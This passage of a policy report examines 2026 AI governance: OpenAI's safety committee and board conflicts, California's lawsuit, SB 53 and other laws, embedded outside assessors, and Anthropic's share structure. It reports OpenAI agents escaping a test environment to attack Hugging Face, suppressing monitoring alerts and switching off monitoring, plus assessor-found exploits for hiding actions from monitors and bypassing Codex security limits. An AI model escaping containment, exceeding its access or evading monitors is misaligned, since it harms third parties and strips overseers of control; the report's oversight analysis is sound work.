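This record is fairly encouraging about OpenAI's managers, who several times gave up progress they could have kept. It contains much less evidence about the SSC. As with Anthropic's Trust, outsiders cannot tell whether managers acted because they expected the committee to object or would have done the same without it.

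In May 2026 OpenAI had published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new policy mostly covers models that OpenAI offers outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The new policy says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, while the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside testers. California can penalize OpenAI for violating the newer policy, so the company faces legal consequences mainly for breaking its weaker promises.

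### Overlapping boards and Paul Christiano's appointment

The restructuring agreements gave the OpenAI Foundation until late October 2026 to find a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the company's board. It met the requirement on September 9 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust.

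Christiano joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

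His appointment gives the committee a second member who can question test results on technical grounds, an ability critics say Anthropic's Trust lacks. As an observer, he can also hear what managers tell the company's directors. But he joined six days after Astra's release began, so he had no vote in any review before the release.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. To get the full board's backing against the company, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine to reach a majority of six. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard from campaigners who doubt that the arrangement can work, the Foundation did "the bare minimum" and timed the appointment for good publicity. The July attack may well have influenced the timing. But a director chosen partly for publicity can still be independent, and Christiano's first public act was to criticize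 the industry he had agreed to oversee.

Several directors have business interests that a safety decision could affect. The companies that Vélez and Vince run are significant customers of OpenAI. A customer may want new models sooner, although a financial company would also suffer if those models made cyberattacks easier. The *OpenAI Report Card* draws on documents from Musk's lawsuit for other examples:

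- OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo personally own shares in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has been in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI.

D'Angelo's shares are the most relevant to the SSC, because he was one of its four members when OpenAI reorganized it in 2024. A long halt to training could reduce OpenAI's need for chips, and a supplier's shareholders might lose money. The rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety questions forbids him to take that possible loss into account, but it does not require him to sell the shares or stay out of the vote.

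### A committee of part-time directors

All the SSC's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive.

The Foundation has mostly built up its charitable work. In March it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year and announced that it would recruit an executive director to oversee them, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It hired Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, to lead its grants on making society resilient to AI, and the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen to lead those on health. The pledge is a large increase from the $7.6 million the Foundation gave away in 2024.

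Twenty engineers for the SSC at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of the money pledged for grants. The Foundation might not have to pay, because the agreements oblige the company to provide the staff the Foundation reasonably needs. Either the Foundation has not asked for such a staff or OpenAI has not disclosed it. Testimony at the Musk trial by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests that the Foundation may not have asked. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", without mentioning its power to stop a release.

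The SSC has no staff of its own, so it depends on employees who are willing to speak up. Korbak and his two colleagues warned the committee in a letter that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. But if employees are afraid to speak up, the SSC would lose one of the few ways it can get bad news without going through managers.

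### California's lawsuit

In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Less than a year later he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 2026. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco.

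The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models without proper oversight when it knew they were dangerous, while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also accuses the company of stonewalling by answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

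OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Some of the others may have been trivial, and the two counts may not use the same definition. If they do, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), the attorney general met regularly with OpenAI's leaders under the restructuring agreements but still had to use subpoenas, and his office maintains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

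OpenAI rejects this account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri described the company's response to the attack as "extensive and transparent" and said it had engaged constructively with the state, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

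Bonta based the suit on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any company. He therefore did not have to prove what the mission-only rule requires or what a director was thinking. He could also sue the company directly, although only the Foundation signed the memorandum with his office.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because a judge could punish the company for disobeying it.

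### The annual report and two scorecards

The agreements require annual mission reports from OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, the company had published none by September 2026, and the first was expected around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October. None appears to have come out by the end of November. An ordinary reading of "annually" suggests that the report is late, though OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year takes time to prepare.

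As a result, the public has no official account of what the SSC did in its first year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had delayed a release, what it knew before the Hugging Face attack, what resources it had, and what the company counts as a safety decision. The agreements do not oblige OpenAI to answer. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to "benefit humanity". OpenAI could support that claim with a report about its grants for medical research.

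Without an official report, the fullest accounts come from campaigners. Not For Private Gain examined each of 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Rating in September 2026 | Number of commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
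| Compliance uncertain | 1 | The company has the required independent committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety |
| To be determined | 2 | The company publishes an annual report |

Christiano's appointment has since settled the other undetermined item. The largest group of items is rated "presumed compliant", meaning the campaign saw no sign of a breach but usually could not confirm that OpenAI had complied. Even the rating for the SSC's power to halt releases is based on a few sentences from Kolter in court.

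Both scorecards come from people who thought the restructuring gave away too much, and readers should allow for that. *Not For Private Gain* is the more careful of the two, crediting OpenAI for the SSC's delays and the quality of its charitable hires, and acknowledging how much information it lacks. The *OpenAI Report Card* uses harsher language and accuses the company of having "dismantled" safety teams, most recently its Preparedness team, shortly before the July attack. A company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so the number of closures does not measure how much safety work has stopped.

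OpenAI's own account concentrates on engineering. Two days after California sued, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life, from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release, and a process for disclosing incidents. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI wrote that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". These measures may do more to prevent another attack than any change to the board would, but the managers who run them are the people the SSC is supposed to check.

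### The essay of November 30, 2026

On the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) surpasses humans. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed requiring AI developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to the Free Press Journal, they wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

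OpenAI proposes to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next, and n is the number of predictions. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 25 percent would have a perplexity of 4. At 50 percent, its perplexity would be 2, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI promises to publish its progress on this measure over time, although competitors could learn from it.

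This promise is more specific than the rest of the essay, but the figure depends on which text the company uses for the test and how it divides that text into pieces. Outsiders could not compare two laboratories that used different texts. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity on ordinary text, so OpenAI is right to propose other evaluations as well. The company wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. That standard would be easier to trust if OpenAI explained how Astra would have fared against it.

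The essay calls for shared standards but concedes that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Somebody has to exercise that judgment, and the Free Press Journal's summary mentions no role for the SSC or the Foundation. The SSC could already block the release of a model that exceeded a limit. But OpenAI could breach a limit on AI capabilities as soon as it trained the model, before anyone proposed a release. To back the promise, the Foundation could give the SSC an explicit right to stop a training run at a published threshold, and the company could record each use of that right in its annual report.

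California's lawsuit might help enforce part of the promise in the meantime. Bonta is asking a court to treat OpenAI's earlier safety assurances as misleading business statements. If he wins, a company that promised to publish its perplexity figures and then hid the bad ones could face a similar lawsuit. A court would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI had given up humanity's control over its future.

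## Reporting required by law, auditors and embedded assessors

California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses general laws on business practices and public nuisances. Since January 1, 2026, the state has also had a law specifically for advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). California was the first state to enact a statute aimed at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law lets each developer write its own safety policy but makes it illegal to break that policy.

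### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). It must also publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

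Because *California SB 53* (2025) uses the words "comply with", a company that promised outside tests before each release and then skipped them would now be breaking the law. Previously, it would have faced little more than bad press. SB 53 does not set danger thresholds or make outside tests compulsory. The legislature wrote in the act that it meant to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

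Developers also have to publish a report on each new frontier model before they make it available to others (De, *California Enacts SB 53*). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing its model card, and that delay would be harder to defend today. Google could still argue that the rule doesn't cover an "experimental" release, because the law exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

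SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about how well they have followed their frameworks. A company has a defense if its statement was in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to the legislature's analysis of *SB 53*. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. An event without injuries can count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that showed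 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 probably depended on whether the agents' behavior met those conditions. Many of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI later admitted to the attorney general may not have counted.

Employees who assess or manage these risks may report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. They can sue if the company retaliates, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains. The list does not include outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two colleagues, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An employee who took a concern to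 an evaluator such as METR, rather than to the attorney general, might have no protection under SB 53.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In this report's first example, a company gained $2 billion by releasing a model without the promised tests. The attorney general would have to prove 2,000 violations at the maximum penalty to cancel that gain. SB 53's fines therefore add little to L, the loss from a breach. The law probably has more effect on p, the chance of detection and punishment, because it requires companies to create a public record and authorizes one official to act on it.

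### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show regulators in another way that it complies.

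Companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model, so regulators see evidence that the public does not. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Companies therefore have less room to comply by promising little than they do under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is closer to California's law. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

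| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

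A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. The company in the first example would still be $500 million better off breaking its promise and paying the maximum fine, but the fine combined with lost customers or a lawsuit could change its decision.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could compare what a developer did with what it promised in its framework, a task that SB 53 leaves largely to employees, journalists and the attorney general. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the approach of all three state measures into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also asked Congress to strengthen CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models.

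### Why a company may promise less

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out. For example, a company could describe its use of outside evaluators by writing that they "will" test every major model or that they "may" do so. If it releases ten models a year and expects to miss one test because of a tight schedule, writing "will" exposes it to a fine of up to $1 million a year, while writing "may" exposes it to no fine.

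A large developer can easily afford $1 million. Its lawyers would probably worry more about the other possible consequences of a proven violation, such as lawsuits, questions from investors and bad press. That risk makes a company more likely to keep the promises in its framework, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to hedge them with words like "may".

An early dispute over SB 53 showed that a specific promise can expose a company to accusations of breaking the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a model at that level to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release. Fortune reported that month that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required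 safeguards against misaligned behavior.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. It said its tests had not found such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. No official finding on the allegation is publicly known.

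If OpenAI's reading was reasonable, the good-faith defense would probably protect what it said about its compliance. But a company that wins such a dispute because its policy is unclear has little reason to clarify the policy.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI designated its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* as the framework that SB 53 requires and kept the Preparedness Framework as a separate policy. Not For Private Gain found four areas in which the new document commits OpenAI to less than the Preparedness Framework does, though it covers more in some other areas.

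| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous capabilities | Further development stops at the critical level | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but no explicit rule to stop development |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations |
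| Models used inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Loss of control | Several related subjects for research | Three risk tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Manipulation of people | Left to other policies | Included, but without tiers |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

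The new framework's additions mostly commit OpenAI to study more kinds of risk and smaller disasters. The weaker clauses concern stopping development and giving outsiders access, which are the commitments most likely to delay the company or reduce its control. This pattern would be expected if OpenAI had narrowed its promises to limit its legal exposure, but it does not prove that motive.

OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. Keeping the two separate is reasonable because California and the EU each define risks and covered models differently, and OpenAI may want to revise its internal methods as the science changes. Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate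 from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies' most far-reaching promises are in the document with less legal force.

OpenAI's narrower document still contains promises that outsiders can check. It states that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments "with restricted egress by default", meaning it limits their outgoing connections. About six weeks after OpenAI published this, its agents escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. California could argue that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. OpenAI could reply that it had restricted the connections and the agents had found a flaw. OpenAI could also point out that the sentence appears in a list of protections against disloyal staff.

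OpenAI's general counsel and executives, among others, can propose changes to the new framework. The Safety and Security Committee receives material updates "for oversight", but the document doesn't require the committee to approve them.

### Enforcing promises outside SB 53

The law still applies to a promise that a developer moves out of its legally required framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Other laws apply as well. In its November suit, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. If a court agrees, a developer could face penalties for publicizing a voluntary policy and then ignoring it.

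The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's profits from risky testing would be hard to calculate, but giving them up could cost the company far more than a fixed fine, because the amount would rise with what it gained by breaking its promise.

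Private groups that have lost money or property can also sue under California's unfair competition law. In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other organizations used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they cannot reliably control. This argument does not depend on the companies having broken a particular safety framework.

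Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies themselves. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. California's suit uses OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Developers may respond by publishing fewer frank warnings, just as they may respond to SB 53 by making fewer firm promises. A duty to report certain facts reduces this temptation, because developers can then also be penalized for staying silent.

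The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating the industry. On October 14, 2026, it served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that exposes the company to penalties if it breaks the order.

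### How embedded assessors work

Regulators and auditors often get involved only after a problem has occurred. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with working access inside a developer, may be able to notice a problem while staff can still fix it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

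OpenAI tried the idea from July 21 to August 11, 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The two researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. They could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

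During this short visit, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass security limits and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

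OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers of the summary couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed a few technical details or a major finding.

Anthropic and OpenAI soon promised much more. In September 2026 Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic pledged to give them the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. On November 16, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

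| Assessor | Main task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
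| Goodfire | Analyze the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

### OpenAI's terms, from access to publication

The assessor and the company first agree on the scope of an engagement. METR chooses its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI will let it study, but it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Mowshowitz reports that METR had also asked to analyze internal incidents.

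OpenAI then provides what it thinks the task needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company may withhold material from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This rule is useful, but assessors cannot easily test the company's reasons for withholding a file they have never seen.

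OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

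The choice of which employees to interview can strongly affect what an assessor learns. Suppose 10 of the 200 people working on a model know about a serious flaw, and an assessor interviews 20 people. If the assessor picks them at random, the chance of interviewing at least one person who knows is about 66 percent. If managers choose them, the chance could be zero, even if they choose for innocent reasons such as seniority. The rule about unapproved contacts also discourages worried employees from coming forward, because the company will learn of the contact.

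Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. It cannot publish something it learned in a conversation with an employee unless it confirms the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI might cooperate to avoid the embarrassment of a public statement that it would not confirm an important point.

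Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

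Some limits are reasonable, because unrestricted assessors could accidentally carry trade secrets to a rival or expose employees' private messages. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would have trouble doing the job. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors may considerably improve the evidence about models but do little to detect broken promises. Transluce's planned second assessment comes closest to such a check, since it would include information on how test results influence release decisions.

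### Who chooses the assessors and whether they can stop a release

OpenAI chose the four organizations, and all are credible. But their contracts are short, and an assessor that wants another has some reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

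Payment can create a similar conflict. METR's practice has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment protects its judgment but leaves it dependent on donors. A system that had to cover every major release would probably need steadier funding.

Financial auditing offers one solution. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. The law also created a body to inspect auditors. OpenAI could likewise let its Safety and Security Committee choose the assessors and decide whether to renew their contracts. Similarly, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must already approve the choice of outside reviewer for the company's Risk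 Reports. Employee-level access would make Anthropic's embedded evaluators more useful than OpenAI's if they can speak to any employee and publish without the company's consent.

The known terms for OpenAI's assessors cover access and reporting but give them no authority to stop anything. If Apollo found in its second month that a model was hiding its intentions, it would have to persuade OpenAI to hold the model back. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the release, but only if it heard about the finding in time. A requirement to send urgent findings directly to the committee within a day or two would get the technical evidence to the people who can veto a release.

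### The White House accord and compulsory audits

OpenAI says its assessor program also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, ITPro reports. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the accord on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

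These commitments could work well together, because an auditor can tell a board committee when managers are not following the company's controls. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A company could hire a friendly auditor, give it a narrow task and claim to have complied. If that claim misled customers, the FTC or state attorneys general could still act against the company for deception.

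OpenAI has asked for stronger rules than the accord contains. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom after the Hugging Face attack to support adding independent audits and shutdown controls to SB 53. The report card criticizes OpenAI for leaving its own reforms voluntary. A legal requirement would help a careful developer by making its rivals pay for audits and accept the delays too. It would also make it harder for a company to end its audits after a bad result.

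Compulsory audits would reduce companies' temptation to promise less only if auditors could judge the safety framework as well as the company's compliance with it. An auditor who checked only compliance would have to pass a company that followed a framework requiring almost nothing. Annual audits may also be too slow for this industry. If a developer releases a new model every two months, an annual auditor could find a problem after five more models have been released.

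## Anthropic's stock market listing and the new division of votes

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it came under a system of compulsory reporting much older than SB 53. It filed its prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on October 26, 2026, and listed on Nasdaq in November at $83 a share, raising $81.3 billion. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the company had a strong reason to describe itself accurately. It also used the listing to change how its votes are divided, giving the founders more power and changing who can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

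### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
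| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

The founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote however many shares Anthropic issues. If the company doubled its Class A stock to buy a rival, existing Class A holders would have half their former percentage of that vote, while the Class F share's percentage would not change.

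Investors paid $81.3 billion at $83 a share, which comes to about 980 million shares. The founders' holdings listed by Financial Express imply that Anthropic now has about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the buyers hold roughly 13 percent of the class and 6.5 percent of the general vote. Anthropic warned them that they generally could not change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

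Class N shares partly address Zach Stein-Perlman's worry that Amazon and Google might hold enough votes to abolish the Trust. The two companies cannot use their Class N shares in general votes, and the shares regain a vote only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price, but the fund cannot use them to vote against the founders.

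### How seven founders cast one vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, regardless of stake size, and the majority decides, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three colleagues to agree, so he has less personal control than Elon Musk has at SpaceX.

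If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For instance, if six remaining founders split three to three on a shareholder proposal that 70 percent of Class A votes support, the Class F vote would also divide 70 to 30, and the proposal would pass. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a general vote, but only when the founders fail to reach a majority.

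As founders leave, the number needed for a majority falls, from three when there are five founders to two when there are three. The Class F share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, so two people could control the general vote shortly before the share lapses. Dario and Daniela Amodei are siblings, and if both were among the last three founders, they could outvote the third.

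A founder can give away up to 98 percent of their shares and still have a say over the Class F vote. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent. Each held about 240 million shares before the offering, worth nearly $20 billion at $83 a share. Each would have about $4 billion left after giving away 80 percent, or about $400 million after giving away 98 percent. At that level, a 1 percent rise in the share price would add $4 million to a founder's wealth, compared with $200 million today.

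Smaller stakes give the founders less personal reason to rush out a profitable model. They also mean the people casting the deciding vote would bear less of the loss from a bad commercial decision. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

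When the Class F share lapses, Class A holders will have the whole general vote. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL. A hostile investor therefore could not replace the whole board at one annual meeting. The employees' Class E shares will expire when the Class F share does, but the Trust's Class T share has no end date.

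Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the Trust will run it after that. He expects the handover to come well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates a singularity, a period of runaway AI progress. If he is right, the Trust will be most powerful only after the decisions it was created to influence have been made.

### Three seats for each side and one in between

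*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), sets out who elected the company's directors as of early October, just before the prospectus became public. Press accounts of the prospectus describe a different division of votes afterwards.

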